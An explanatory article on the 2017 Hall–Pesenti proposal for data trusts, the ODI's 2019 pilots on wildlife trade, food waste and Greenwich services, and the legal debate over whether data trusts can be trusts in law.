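# Wendy Hall's 2017 proposal for data trusts and what became of it

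## What did the 2017 review propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A data trust, in the broadest sense, is an arrangement for sharing or managing data under agreed rules. The phrase entered British government policy on 15 October 2017 with *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, an independent review that Theresa May's government had commissioned from Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti. Hall is Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton, and Pesenti was then chief executive of BenevolentTech, an AI company. Most of the review's 18 recommendations dealt with training people, organising research and getting businesses and public bodies to adopt AI. The first three dealt with data, beginning with data trusts.

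### Trusts and data rights

The word "trust" has a settled meaning in English law, and much of the later argument about data trusts depends on that meaning. A grandmother who wants to leave a house to a six-year-old girl can transfer it to two trustees, who become its legal owners and may let, repair or sell it, but only for the child's benefit. They owe the child, who is called the beneficiary, a fiduciary duty. This is a duty of undivided loyalty, which forbids them to rent the house cheaply to a friend or keep part of the rent. If they do, she can take them to court, through an adult while she is young. If a trustee goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the house. A legal trust can also serve a charitable purpose instead of particular people.

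In data protection law, the person whom the data describe is the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the data controller. Data subjects have data rights, which let them see what an organisation holds about them, ask it to erase the data in some circumstances, and take a copy elsewhere. The last of these rights, portability, arrived with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. It covers only data that the person provided, and only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract and processes the data by automated means.

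None of this makes the data subject an owner. Javier Ruiz, in his *Brief for oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*, cited a 2014 Court of Appeal judgment as establishing that nobody in the UK can own pure data. Ruiz was policy director of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. If he is right, a patient cannot hand her medical records to a trustee the way the grandmother hands over the house. Lawyers later considered whether she could hand over something else, such as her data rights.

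### Every agreement from a blank page

AI systems learn from data, and the organisation that has the useful data is often not the one that wants to build the system. Hall and Pesenti addressed the easier part of this problem in their second and third recommendations (UK Government, *Recommendations of the review*, 2017). They proposed that publicly funded research should come with its underlying data in machine-readable form, and that anyone with the right to read published research should by default also have the right to mine it by computer.

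However, patient records and much commercial data cannot go on a public website. A company that wants such data has to reach an agreement with whoever holds it, and Hall and Pesenti complained that the two sides negotiate each agreement from scratch. The legal work costs about the same whatever the company's size. This favours large firms, which can pay for it and already hold a great deal of their own data.

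Hall and Pesenti took examples from health care, citing the symptom-checking start-up Your.MD's dealings with the National Health Service (NHS) and those of DeepMind, Google's London AI company, with the Royal Free Hospital. The Royal Free case shows that organisations with money and lawyers can still make a bad agreement. The hospital shared the records of up to 1.6 million patients on the principle of implied consent, with no obligation to tell them, as the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence complained in The Guardian's *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016). The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the arrangement broke data privacy rules, as Silicon UK noted in its report on the review. A standard agreement already reviewed by lawyers and regulators might have spared both sides that ruling, which is perhaps the best argument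 for Hall and Pesenti's proposal.

A House of Lords select committee on AI took evidence on the same subject over the following months and published it in *AI in the UK* (2018). Universities, charities and small firms told the committee that they could not easily get hold of large, good datasets. To show what it takes to build one from nothing, Mercedes Bunz of the University of Westminster cited ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that employed 48,940 people in 167 countries at its peak. Several witnesses disliked one-off deals between public bodies and companies, though for a different reason from Hall and Pesenti's. They thought the taxpayer was getting poor value. The Confederation of British Industry disputed the premise, arguing that raw data has no intrinsic value and that the value comes from the skill of the firms that process it.

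Most of this evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the outcome, and a template agreement could not remove some of the obstacles described. The committee heard from University College London and others that some start-ups need customers' data to build their service but cannot attract customers until the service works. Other start-ups cannot convince a public body that they are credible. A repeatable agreement backed by a known organisation would help the second group, since a hospital would not have to judge an unfamiliar company unaided. It would do little for the first group, and it would not address the many NHS records that were still on paper.

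### Recommendation 1

Hall and Pesenti asked government and industry to run a programme to develop data trusts, which they described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" between organisations holding data and organisations wanting to use it for AI. The programme would gather evidence, develop the frameworks, and then try them out in one or two sectors. To count as "proven", the frameworks had to work in a trial before anyone could recommend them to organisations wary of sharing data, such as hospitals.

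The review suggested transport for the trial, which is a little surprising after the examples from medicine. One possible reason is that much transport data describes buses and trains rather than people, so a mistake would do less harm. The sector also had a success to build on. Transport for London was already releasing live departure times under its own terms and conditions, and witnesses before the Lords committee said that data had led to apps such as Citymapper.

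The review proposed a new body, the Data Trusts Support Organisation, to help a data holder and a data user form a data trust for their own purpose. The organisation would be the trustee by default if they chose no other. The plan was for many small data trusts rather than a single national store of data.

In a passage quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, Hall and Pesenti wrote that data trusts are "not a legal entity or institution" and called them "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework". This description rules out less than it seems to, because an ordinary English legal trust is also a set of relationships and not a legal entity. It cannot own a house or sue a tenant, so its trustees do those things in their own names.

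The clearer difference between a legal trust and Hall and Pesenti's data trust is whom the trustee serves. In a legal trust, the trustee serves the beneficiary or a charitable purpose. The parties to the data trust are a data holder and a data user, who are bargaining with each other. The holder wants narrow uses and a good share of the proceeds, and the user wants the reverse. Nobody can be undividedly loyal to both, so this trustee looks more like a referee. The word "trustee" would fit much better if the trustee were loyal to the patients, but they are not parties to the data trust.

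Hall and Pesenti also foresaw that data trusts might later become an "official legal construct". They probably wanted to begin with contracts and standard terms, and to leave any change in the law until the trials had shown a need for it. That was a practical way to start, but it meant that people began using "trust" and "trustee" before anyone had settled what the words meant, and supplied their own meanings. The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit that ran the 2019 pilots, has called a data trust "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data" while adding that its data trusts are not legal trusts.

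### An illustration

In this invented example of how the parts would fit together, a hospital has 200,000 photographs of patients' retinas, and a company with twelve employees wants to train an AI system to spot diabetic eye disease in such photographs. Neither has done anything like this before, so they go to the Data Trusts Support Organisation for help.

The hospital and the company first agree that the hospital will provide the photographs, each patient's age and the eventual diagnosis, with names and addresses removed. They then agree that the company may train and test one system for diabetic eye disease, but may not sell the photographs or try to identify the patients. Finally, they agree that the photographs will stay on a secure server at the hospital, where the company's engineers can log in to use them for two years.

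The parties take longest to agree on how to divide the commercial value. The hospital wants free use of the finished system and three per cent of sales to anyone else, and gets both after some argument. Real parties have found this hard. According to Ruiz, DeepMind claimed ownership in its NHS contracts of any intellectual property that came out of the work. He doubted that anyone could say exactly what that property was. An engineer at a leading AI company had told Ruiz's group that the company could not fully share what a system had learned without sharing the whole model.

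The two sides name no trustee, so the support organisation takes the job. In the second year the company asks to use the same photographs to predict heart disease. That is outside the agreed purpose, so the trustee sends the company back to the hospital to negotiate. Meanwhile a hospital in another city starts talks with a different company, using the same terms with the details changed. The saving comes from this second negotiation. The first hospital and company may well have spent as much as a bespoke contract would have cost.

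A patient whose retinal photograph is in the collection keeps whatever data rights she had, and the hospital must still obey data protection law, because Hall and Pesenti's data trusts have to comply with the parties' existing obligations. But she takes no part in the decision when the company asks about heart disease, or in choosing the trustee. If the hospital has made the photographs truly anonymous, data protection law no longer covers them and she has even less say.

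How safe a person is depends on how well their data is anonymised. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute told the Lords committee that AI was very efficient at re-identifying people, even when their data had been anonymised fairly carefully. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had lost patience with the demand for perfection and told the committee there was "anonymisation that is sufficient". The committee agreed with Denham for most purposes.

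### Earlier proposals

The idea of applying trusts to data was already more than ten years old. The law scholar Lilian Edwards presented it in a 2003 conference paper and developed it in *Reconstructing Consumer Privacy Protection On-line* (2004). She thought European data protection law was outdated in a world of multinational companies and constant data flows across borders, so she compared the consumer and the company collecting her data with the parties to a common-law trust. She proposed a "privacy tax" on the profits of companies that collect and process data. The money could compensate people for privacy harms without their having to prove fault, and pay for better enforcement. She drew partly on a scheme by William Fisher of Harvard to pay copyright holders whose music people were swapping online. Her aim was to make consumers confident enough to shop online, a very different purpose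 from training AI systems.

Lawrence came much closer in his blog post *data trusts* (2016) and, a few days later, in the Guardian article. He proposed that people pool their data and appoint trustees to manage it. Members would give up some of their rights to the trustees, who would become the data controllers and bargain with hospitals and companies on the members' behalf. A data trust for a particular disease might attract patients, their relatives and some altruists. If members could withdraw their data and join another trust, data trusts would have to compete for them. Lawrence dated the idea to conversations in early 2015 with Jonathan Price, a barrister.

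Lawrence's model was the Victorian land society. After the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who owned freehold land, these societies bought large tracts and divided them among members who could never have afforded one alone. Lawrence saw a difficulty that the land societies did not have, which is that genetic data and photographs of several people reveal something about relatives and friends who never joined.

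Lawrence's proposal and Hall and Pesenti's appeared within eighteen months of each other. Both used the name "data trust" and had the Royal Free in the background, but their trustees answer to different people. Lawrence's trustees act for the patients, who pool their data mainly so that they are strong enough to bargain. Hall and Pesenti's trustee oversees a bargain between two organisations, with the main aim of making such bargains cheaper. Lawrence later developed his version with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix into what they call the bottom-up data trust.

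### Reactions in 2017 and 2018

The first press reports gave different impressions of what Hall and Pesenti wanted. The day after the review was published, Artificial Lawyer's *UK Gov-Backed Report Calls for AI Data Trusts; Praises Legal Sector* (2017) described data trusts as "legally binding, long term, framework arrangements", while Out-Law reported that they were not legal entities. Both descriptions can be true, since a contract binds the people who sign it without creating a new legal entity.

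UK Parliament's *who should own your data* (2017) records that the Lords committee held its hearing on data on 31 October 2017, and Ruiz's notes for the committee contain the most pointed early criticisms. He agreed with some of the recommendations on access to data but thought that data trusts needed "much more discussion". He argued that Hall and Pesenti had treated people's worries about data as obstacles to get round, when some of those worries might be reasons to stop a project altogether, and that they had left the question of who benefits as an afterthought. His most serious objection was to the repeatable framework itself, which was the main thing Hall and Pesenti were offering. A framework may make access simpler for companies, but people need to know about each use of their data, including who is behind it and what it is for, and a general description of the framework will not tell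 them that.

The government said it would adopt the recommendation. In April 2018 the Lords committee supported the plan, with one large reservation. People whose personal data was in a data trust, it wrote, "would have no means by which they could make their views heard". It recommended regular consultation, personal data representatives or some other way for them to express their views. It also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to help set up data trusts, and to advise public bodies on what their data was worth before they traded it away.

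Ministers replied in June, in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). On representation, they promised to "consider how best to develop governance structures" that would include the individuals and organisations concerned. This committed them only to considering the question, and it grouped patients with hospitals and companies. They also suggested that small firms might use data trusts to pool resources and prepare data together, and so compete with larger rivals. This differed from the arrangement Hall and Pesenti had described, a deal between an organisation with data and one without it, and an alliance of small firms would have different disputes to settle. Ministers gave the work of creating data trusts to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council,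 the last two of which they were still setting up.

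## What did the 2019 pilots test, and what did they find?

The government took up Hall and Pesenti's first recommendation in its AI Sector Deal, a joint policy of the digital and business departments. The deal committed ministers only to exploring the potential of data trusts, not to a programme to develop them. In 2018 the ODI joined the Office for AI and Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, to do this exploratory work. The ODI was already studying data trusts in a research programme that Innovate UK was funding with £8 million over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *Open Data Institute releases funding for ethical data sharing projects*.

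Three pilots ran from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. The Office for AI paid for one on the illegal wildlife trade and one on food waste, and Innovate UK paid for one on city services in the London borough of Greenwich. The UK government announced more than £700,000 for the programme.

In summer 2018 the ODI and the government asked their networks for organisations interested in piloting a data trust, and drew up a long list of volunteers. According to notes from the ODI's *Data Trust Exploration Group* (2019), a panel of outside advisers, the ODI wanted to select a mix of local and international problems, of personal and non-personal data, and of public, private and charitable data holders. It also favoured groups that were likely to take an active part and might carry out the design afterwards.

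### A stricter definition

In October 2018, the ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure for independent stewardship of data. It had found several broad definitions in use and worried that people were misunderstanding each other. People or organisations with data would give some of their control over it to trustees, who would decide who could use the data and for what. The trustees would owe a fiduciary duty to the beneficiaries. A data trust would also need a clear purpose, a set way of making decisions, an account of how it shared the benefits, and sustainable funding.

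This was more formal than Hall and Pesenti's set of relationships, and it gave the trustee more power. In the retinal photograph example, the trustee would decide on the company's heart disease request instead of sending it back to the hospital. The ODI wrote in its final report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted, that data holders and data users might have no part in decisions about access, or might take part without being able to dominate.

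It is less clear whom the trustee would be loyal to. The ODI counted both the data users and the people who benefit from what those users create as beneficiaries. The company would want a high price for its finished system and patients would want a low one, and the trustee would owe a duty to both. By April 2019 the ODI's lawyers had advised against using legal trusts, but the ODI kept the independent trustees and their binding responsibilities.

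### What three months could establish

The ODI had said in October that it needed pilots to find out whether the model worked in the real world and increased access to data while retaining trust. Wells (2019), who announced the pilots for the ODI in January, described a more modest goal for the first stage, which was to produce a blueprint for a data trust and recommendations for what it could become.

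The teams interviewed data holders and likely data users, took legal advice, and worked out how trustees might make decisions and how a user might apply for data. They also judged whether a data trust was viable in each of the three settings. The organisations taking part received a design in return for their time. Nobody set up a data trust during the programme, so no trustees received an application for data. The pilots therefore could not test whether a working data trust increases data sharing or whether people trust it.

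Hall and Pesenti had wanted a trial after the design work, but the programme did not reach that stage. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* still listed the three pilots as its achievement on safe and scalable data sharing.

All three pilots started from organisations that hold data, an approach the ODI preferred, as *Data trusts in 2020* explains. They did not test Lawrence's proposal, which starts from the patients.

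### Wildlife trade

WILDLABS is an online community for conservation technology, founded by six conservation organisations including the World Wildlife Fund and the Zoological Society of London. Its members hold photographs of endangered species from around the world. Developers wanted those photographs, along with shipping invoices, to train AI systems that would help border officers use a smartphone to identify illegal animals and animal products.

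The ODI found a conflict between academics, who had collected data for research, and developers, who wanted to build applications with it. Separate organisations held the data, and its holders and users were as far apart as Peru and Mongolia, so a data trust would have to work under several countries' laws. Some of the intelligence about smuggling was too sensitive to release. The pilot team interviewed 18 experts and considered a data trust that would find, check and store the images and share them with suitable organisations.

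The second use WILDLABS had in mind was training systems on camera-trap pictures and acoustic-sensor recordings so that they could raise an alarm at the sound of a gunshot or chainsaw. The case for a data trust was weak here. Bunting and Lansdell noted in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* (2019) that the immediate opportunity was for cloud companies to host open data free of charge, and that it was unclear whether a data trust would add anything. Sound recordings run to terabytes, and storing and processing them can cost tens of thousands of pounds, an expense that independent trustees would not reduce.

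The first use had more promise, and when the ODI launched the findings in April 2019, it named the wildlife pilot as one that deserved funding for a next phase. WILDLABS said it was keen to raise the money, but it was still looking when De Silva and Maxwell (2020) reviewed the project for the OECD in *WILDLABS TECH HUB*. Maxwell had run the project, so she had good reason to report a data trust if there had been one. The partners won a grant from the UK Space Agency's international programme, but it was for other conservation technology.

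### Food waste

Food manufacturers and retailers know how much they throw away, but they measure it in different ways and regard the figures as commercially sensitive. Policymakers want comparable figures to see where the waste occurs, and the companies could save money. The ODI worked on this with WRAP, a non-profit that promotes the sustainable use of resources, and looked for a model that other countries could copy.

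Britain already had several schemes for sharing such data. WRAP ran some of them, and companies joined voluntarily because they trusted it to keep their figures secure and confidential. WRAP was already doing much of what a data trust would do, so it was harder to say what a new institution would add. One person interviewed for the pilot thought a data trust might make things easier to set up, but said "whether it would materially change the outcomes I don't know".

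The team also had trouble recruiting companies. Tech Monitor quoted the ODI as admitting that "not enough data holders could spare time". Bunting and Lansdell reported the pilot's conclusion that a data trust might have some value, but that the evidence did not show whether the benefits would exceed the costs and risks. No food waste data trust seems to have followed.

### Parking and heating in Greenwich

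Greenwich was taking part in Sharing Cities, an EU programme that was putting sensors into the borough's public services. The pilot looked at two of these services. One was parking for coaches and electric vehicles, where a data trust might combine the borough's sensor data with data from charging-point suppliers and car clubs. Developers could use the combined data to build services for drivers, but the suppliers and clubs regarded their data as commercially sensitive. The parking work was the closest any pilot came to the transport trial Hall and Pesenti had suggested.

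The other was a communal heating system in a block of council housing, supplied by a water source heat pump. Sensors would monitor and control the system to save energy. People interviewed for the pilot pointed out that anyone with the energy data might be able to tell when a resident was out.

The public participation charity Involve had the job of designing how the data trust would make decisions. *Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot* (Burall, Lansdell and Prior) describes a workshop on 15 March 2019, about two weeks before the pilot ended. Fifteen Londoners, each paid £85, discussed the two proposals in groups of five. They were more worried about the heating data because it came from inside people's homes. They could accept sharing the parking data, but not with insurance companies. They wanted to know in near real time who was using their data and why,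 and to be able to opt out.

Few participants trusted councils or the government to run a data trust, which is a problem for one proposed by a council and the Greater London Authority. Their distrust also lends some support to the ODI's insistence on independent trustees. The House of Lords committee had wanted data subjects to have a way of making their views heard, but these participants did not much expect to make decisions themselves, except perhaps about local matters such as their own estate. They mostly wanted competent, accountable trustees. These findings come from 15 people, all with the internet at home, and Burall and colleagues made clear that the group was not representative of London.

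Involve recommended that stakeholders and members of the public help write the rules for access, and that a standing panel of both oversee the trustees. Larger groups of citizens would help review the data trust's performance and any hard cases. This was a general design for any data trust with data about the public. Burall and colleagues did not produce a specific design for parking or heating, because neither proposal had advanced far enough in the time available.

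At the launch, Theo Blackwell, London's chief digital officer, looked forward to developing the concept across the city. In December 2025, Think Digital Partners' *From silos to safeguarding* (2025) reported that London was building a data library, which had connected more than 5,000 datasets. There is no sign that a Greenwich data trust was set up before it.

### Who decides, and what can be reused

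Bunting and Lansdell, who drew lessons from all three pilots, divided a data trust's life into four stages. The founders first agree on the problem, the purpose and the values. They then work out what data to share, with whom and on what terms. Once the data trust is operating, it needs rules on governance, enforcement and funding. Finally, it needs a way to judge its performance and a way to close. The ODI's final report lists six stages, with launch and retirement as separate steps.

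Most of these decisions would be familiar to anyone who has set up a charity. The harder question was how trustees should decide who could access data. Many of the data holders interviewed for the pilots wanted a veto over who could use their data and for what. Bunting and Lansdell thought that voting or consensus could work in a small group with similar interests, but such a group could manage with an ordinary data-sharing agreement. In a large and divided group, they argued, the most powerful or best-informed members would dominate the votes, and might block valuable uses while allowing harmful ones.

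They preferred trustees who consult everyone affected, explain themselves and then decide. Their model was the trust port, of which Britain has more than 100, each with an independent board that balances the interests of everyone who depends on the harbour. However, a retailer can decline to share its data, unlike a ship, which has to dock somewhere. Data trusts seem most useful where interests conflict, but data holders also have the most reason to stay out in those cases, because the trustees might overrule them.

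Bunting and Lansdell recognised that a data trust without legal compulsion depends on consent, and they cited inBloom, a $100 million US project to share education data, as a warning. It failed to win enough support and closed after barely a year. Their remedy was deliberation, in which a range of people discuss a question at length before the trustees decide. Deliberation takes time and money, and a data trust with too many rules and vetoes would never decide anything.

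Hall and Pesenti expected savings from repeating the same arrangements across data trusts, so the most important finding for their proposal is that Bunting and Lansdell could not recommend a single decision-making process, or even a set of templates to choose from. Chris Martin of Pinsent Masons, which worked on the wildlife and food waste pilots, likewise said that each data trust needed its own structure and rules. The ODI still called for template agreements and better guidance. Bunting and Lansdell supplied a reusable checklist of decisions, but agreeing on the answers takes the most work. The three pilots were perhaps too different to be a good test of reuse, since two hospitals have much more in common than a heating project and a wildlife project.

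### Money and demand

The ODI's definition of a data trust required sustainable funding, and none of the pilots found any. Parkes, who led the work in Greenwich, had wanted to find out how a new organisation would attract revenue and why anyone would use it. The ODI suggested that governments or philanthropists might pay for data trusts on particular problems, such as climate change or the effects of online advertising. Governments might also make some data trusts compulsory. In March 2019, a government panel on digital competition led by the economist Jason Furman had suggested that regulators might use data trusts to open up data. Compulsion would make data holders take part, but Hall and Pesenti had intended the agreements to be voluntary.

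The most quoted finding was that there was "huge demand" around the world. The ODI's full claim was that organisations wanted "to explore data trusts", and it added that they had different ideas about what data trusts could do. It gave no figure in its launch statement. The closest measures are the long list of would-be pilots from summer 2018 and the 60 applications for 15 places on the Exploration Group. Those are signs of real curiosity, but applying to join an advisory panel takes much less commitment than handing over control of valuable data. In the food waste pilot, too few companies gave up the time the ODI needed from them.

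The ODI also commissioned London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute’s work on data trusts* (2019), which focused on the economic function of data trusts. It based the case for government support on their contribution to productivity and AI, and discussed the market failures they might help correct. Food waste is a plausible example, since a supermarket that reveals its figures risks embarrassment while much of the benefit goes to others. This is a reason to think that organisations share too little data, but it doesn't show that data trusts are the best remedy. The pilots had produced no data sharing from which anyone could estimate the gain.

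### Doubts from the advisers and the ODI

The Exploration Group, which included people from the European Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Open Data China, met online four times between January and April 2019. The ODI recorded that 12 or 13 people came to each of the first two meetings and seven or eight to each of the last two. The ODI also learned from the group that people were concerned about using data trusts for personal data.

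That concern is hard to reconcile with one of the programme's conclusions. Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?* reported that data trusts could be particularly useful where data is sensitive, and personal data is often the most sensitive kind. The pilots did little to settle the matter, because the wildlife images and food waste figures were mostly not about people, and the heating proposal in Greenwich never got its own design.

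At the launch, Jeni Tennison, the ODI's chief executive, said the ODI still needed to learn how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts "so we can trust them". She also called for research into data cooperatives and "people-led data trusts", which she thought might sometimes be more appropriate.

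## Does a data trust have to be a trust in law?

The ODI's advice against legal trusts came from BPE Solicitors, Pinsent Masons and Chris Reed of Queen Mary University of London. Their paper *Data trusts: legal and governance considerations* drew legal lessons from the three pilots and concluded that trust law was "not an appropriate legal structure for data trusts". By the end of 2019, three sets of legal scholars had replied that the lawyers were wrong about trusts.

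The critics were right that English law allows a trust over rights to data. Whether a legal trust is a good way to run a data trust depends on whom the data trust is for.

### Can a trustee hold data?

The lawyers' main objection, quoted in Delacroix and Lawrence's *Bottom-up data Trusts*, was that data "is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". A trustee has to hold property, and Ruiz had already argued that nobody can own pure data. In a 2014 case, a data management company wanted to keep a client's files until the client paid its bill, as a garage may keep a car it has repaired. The Court of Appeal ruled that the company could not, because digital files are not tangible property.

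The property lawyer Ben McFarlane accepted that data is not property in this sense, but did not think that settled the matter. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, he pointed out that lawyers use the word "property" to answer several questions. If a customer owes a builder £100, the builder's right to the money counts as property for the purpose of a trust, but not for the purpose of suing a stranger who interferes with it. Solicitors rely on this every day, since the money in a client account is only a right against the bank, and they hold that right on trust for their clients.

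So the trustee needs a right connected with the data, not ownership of it. In the retinal photograph example, the hospital could give a trustee a contractual right to log in to its server, and the trustee could hold that right on trust. Lau, Penner and Wong (2019), in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*, built their designs on access rights of this kind. They added that, in a dispute between two boxing promoters, the Court of Appeal had even allowed a trust over contractual rights that the holder could not transfer.

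McFarlane doubted, however, that anyone could hold a mere liberty on trust, such as the freedom to walk down a street. A company with a file on its server is free to use the file, but that freedom alone is probably not enough for a trust. Whoever sets up the trust has to base it on a more definite right, such as ownership of the server, copyright in the file or a contractual right of access. This takes careful drafting, but Parliament does not need to redefine property.

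### Whom the trustee serves, and who may profit

The lawyers also objected that the trustees of an ordinary legal trust may consider only the beneficiaries, so they could not open the data to a use that helped the public but not the beneficiaries. The lawyers mentioned charitable trusts as an exception, but did not examine them because they thought charity law would suit only a minority of data trusts.

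Lau and colleagues thought charity law was more generous than that. Research is a charitable purpose if the subject is useful, the results reach other people, and the public or a large enough section of it benefits. It can still be charitable if somebody later makes money from the results. An English court accepted that publishing law reports was charitable, even though lawyers use them to earn a living. Lau and colleagues imagined the British Trust for Ornithology putting years of birdwatchers' records into a charitable trust, whose trustees would give researchers access on suitable terms. The wildlife images from the ODI's pilot might also have qualified.

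A charitable trust, however, has no beneficiaries who can go to court. The Attorney General or a charity regulator enforces it, so a birdwatcher who objected to some use of the records would have to persuade one of them to act. The trustees also cannot run it for profit. An English trust is generally invalid if it is neither charitable nor for the benefit of particular people. McFarlane suggested using the law of a place that allows these trusts, such as the Cayman Islands, and relying on an international convention to make English courts recognise it. This might work in law, but it is unlikely to reassure Londoners who distrust their own council.

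The lawyers' remaining objection was that trustees may not use trust property to benefit themselves "unless the trust deed specifies otherwise", which they thought would put companies off. Lau and colleagues called this objection "clearly wrongly conceived". A trustee may also be a beneficiary, as long as she is not the only one, and she may charge a fee. The law forbids unauthorised profits, such as bribes. The lawyers had partly conceded this by making an exception for what the deed allows, so the practical disagreement is small.

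Lau and colleagues gave an example with two invented companies. Telco has data on where mobile phone users go, and Transhub has data on how people use the trains. They want to combine the two datasets to run the trains better and build apps. They set up a jointly owned trustee company and give it contractual rights of access to both datasets. The trustee holds those rights for Telco and Transhub, and passes them on to other companies the pair own, which build the apps and earn the profits. Property developers use much the same structure when they buy land together.

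This is a legal trust, and it would probably suit the two companies well. But the trustee does what its owners tell it, and the phone users are not beneficiaries, so the arrangement would fail the ODI's test of independent stewardship. A legal trust does not by itself protect the people the data describes.

### The other legal forms

The lawyers considered four alternatives. The table combines the accounts in Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* and SCL's *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019). Emily Barwell, a BPE solicitor who worked on the research, wrote the second.

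| Form | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract between data holders and data users | Flexible, with clauses that others can reuse | No independent steward, and hard to manage when the parties keep changing |
| Company or partnership | Can usually hold assets, has familiar rules, and can give stakeholders seats on the board | Directors owe their duties to the company, which may conflict with the aims of the data trust |
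| Community interest company, a type of company with a social purpose | Already has a regulator, and can distribute profits | The regulator may not accept a data trust, and an "asset lock" restricts what members can take out |
| Scheme run by a public regulator | Someone acting for the public sets the rules and punishes breaches | Does not exist yet, and would need time and government money |

Barwell thought that a contract or a company would usually be best. UK Biobank, which has looked after genetic data and samples from about half a million people since 2006, is a good precedent for using a company. The ODI noted that it is a charitable company whose directors act as charity trustees. An organisation can therefore have independent stewards with serious legal duties without being a trust.

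Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues proposed another form, the data foundation, which would use the Channel Islands' existing law on foundations. A foundation there is a regulated body with a charter and a governing council. It must also have a guardian, who would serve as the independent data steward. The founders can set up the rules and the technology before anyone transfers data, and can admit new members by amending the charter. This avoids the argument over trust law, but British organisations would have to set up the foundation offshore.

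Kieron O'Hara of the University of Southampton, Hall's university, had reached a similar position two months before the lawyers reported. In his white paper, *Data Trusts*, he argued that a data trust works within existing law and adds ethical rules, technical architecture and governance to it. It cannot make an illegal use of data legal. Its requirements would usually be stricter than the law's, and data users would accept them because people give better access to those they trust. He also pointed out that data that isn't about people can still raise problems of trust.

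O'Hara's version is close to what Hall and Pesenti had described, and it suits organisations that want to share data with each other. It is weak on enforcement, because a patient who thinks the stewards have let her down has only whatever remedies are available under contract, company or data protection law. Delacroix and Lawrence could not see what repeatable frameworks of this kind had in common with legal trusts.

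### The bottom-up data trust

Delacroix and Lawrence wanted a legal trust because they were trying to solve a different problem. People give away small amounts of data all day, and companies combine it into a detailed picture of them. Data rights are meant to help, but few people have the time to use them. Some large organisations told researchers that they had never received a request for access, although people had had the right to make one for more than 15 years.

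Suppose 100,000 users of a social network join a bottom-up data trust. Each member places in the trust her rights to see, move and erase her data, on terms she has read beforehand. The data can stay on the network's servers.

The trustee owes the members undivided loyalty. If the members go to court, the trustee has to prove that it acted in their interests. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore rejected the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to give online companies fiduciary duties towards their users. A company that profits from the data also has to please its shareholders, so it cannot give users undivided loyalty.

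The trustee then bargains with the network and lets it use the members' data if it accepts their terms. If the network refuses, the trustee can demand that it erase the data, and can take copies elsewhere. One user doing this would not threaten the network, but 100,000 might. There would be many such trusts, some favouring medical research, some seeking money and some avoiding risk. Members who disliked one trust could switch to another.

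Whether a data trust can be a trust in law depends on whether members can give their data rights to a trustee. Delacroix and Lawrence conceded that members could not do this under the General Data Protection Regulation as it stood. The regulation lets a non-profit body bring complaints and court cases on people's behalf, but the relevant article does not mention the rights of access, erasure or portability. McFarlane called the transfer of these rights a "big 'if'". The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme on data trusts, still listed the question as open in June 2021.

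The boxing case helps only in part. The promoter could not transfer his contracts, so he kept them and became the trustee himself. By the same logic, each member would have to hold her own data rights on trust for the group, rather than pass them to an independent trustee. Delacroix and Lawrence fairly replied that a company or a contractor exercising people's data rights would face the same obstacle, and they wanted legislation to remove it.

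The rights are also limited. A credit reference agency can often refuse erasure, and the right to portability does not apply to it, so a trustee would have little to threaten it with. Delacroix and Lawrence suggested using the right to information to make the agencies more open, which is useful but much weaker than bargaining.

An even harder problem, which Lawrence had seen in 2016, is that some data describes several people at once. If a husband and wife join trusts with opposite policies, it is unclear which trustee decides how the readings from their heating are used. Delacroix and Lawrence proposed family trusts for genetic data and left each trust to set its own rules for members who leave, but they did not claim to have solved the problem.

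Delacroix and Lawrence also worried that only people who already understood data would join. One remedy was to enrol everyone else in publicly funded default trusts, as with pensions, and let them opt out. More people would then belong to a trust, but this would weaken the idea that members choose their own. Van der Sloot and Keymolen, in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, described the general shift from leaving decisions to citizens to having an independent person act for them. Delacroix and Lawrence also asked, but did not answer, who would pay for the trustees' insurance and whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors.

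### One case in three forms

In this invented case, a housing association has put heating sensors in 300 flats. A software company wants to use the readings to train a system that predicts when a heat pump will fail. As in Greenwich, the readings could also show when a tenant is out.

| Form | Who decides | Who can sue | Who may profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trust for the tenants | An independent trustee | The tenants can sue the trustee, and the trustee can sue the software company | The tenants, and anyone else the deed names |
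| Contract | The association and the software company | Those two, and a tenant only if the contract gives her that right | Whoever the contract names |
| Separate company | Its directors | The company can sue the software company, but tenants usually cannot sue the directors | Its shareholders, within any limits in its rules |

In the legal trust, the association gives the trustee a contractual right to the readings, and the trustee holds that right for the tenants. Nobody has to transfer data rights, which avoids the main legal difficulty with the bottom-up data trust. But the tenants depend on the association to set the trust up.

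A year later, a home insurer offers to buy the readings. Under the trust, the trustee must refuse unless the sale is good for the tenants, and a tenant could ask a court to stop it. Under the contract, the association and the software company could agree to give the insurer access. The directors of the separate company might decide to sell because it needs the money. Data protection law applies in every case and might prevent the sale.

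Good drafting can narrow these differences. The contract could ban sales to insurers, and the company could reserve half its board for tenants. Houser and Bagby (2023) explored how a bundle of contracts could place an independent fiduciary between people and large technology companies. However, the parties to a contract can often change it later without asking the tenants, while the association cannot rewrite a trust deed unless it kept the power to do so. A trust may also offer stronger remedies. Porcaro's *In Trust, Data* (2021) argued that beneficiaries could use them to recover unauthorised products made from their data, which might include a second AI system the software company had secretly trained.

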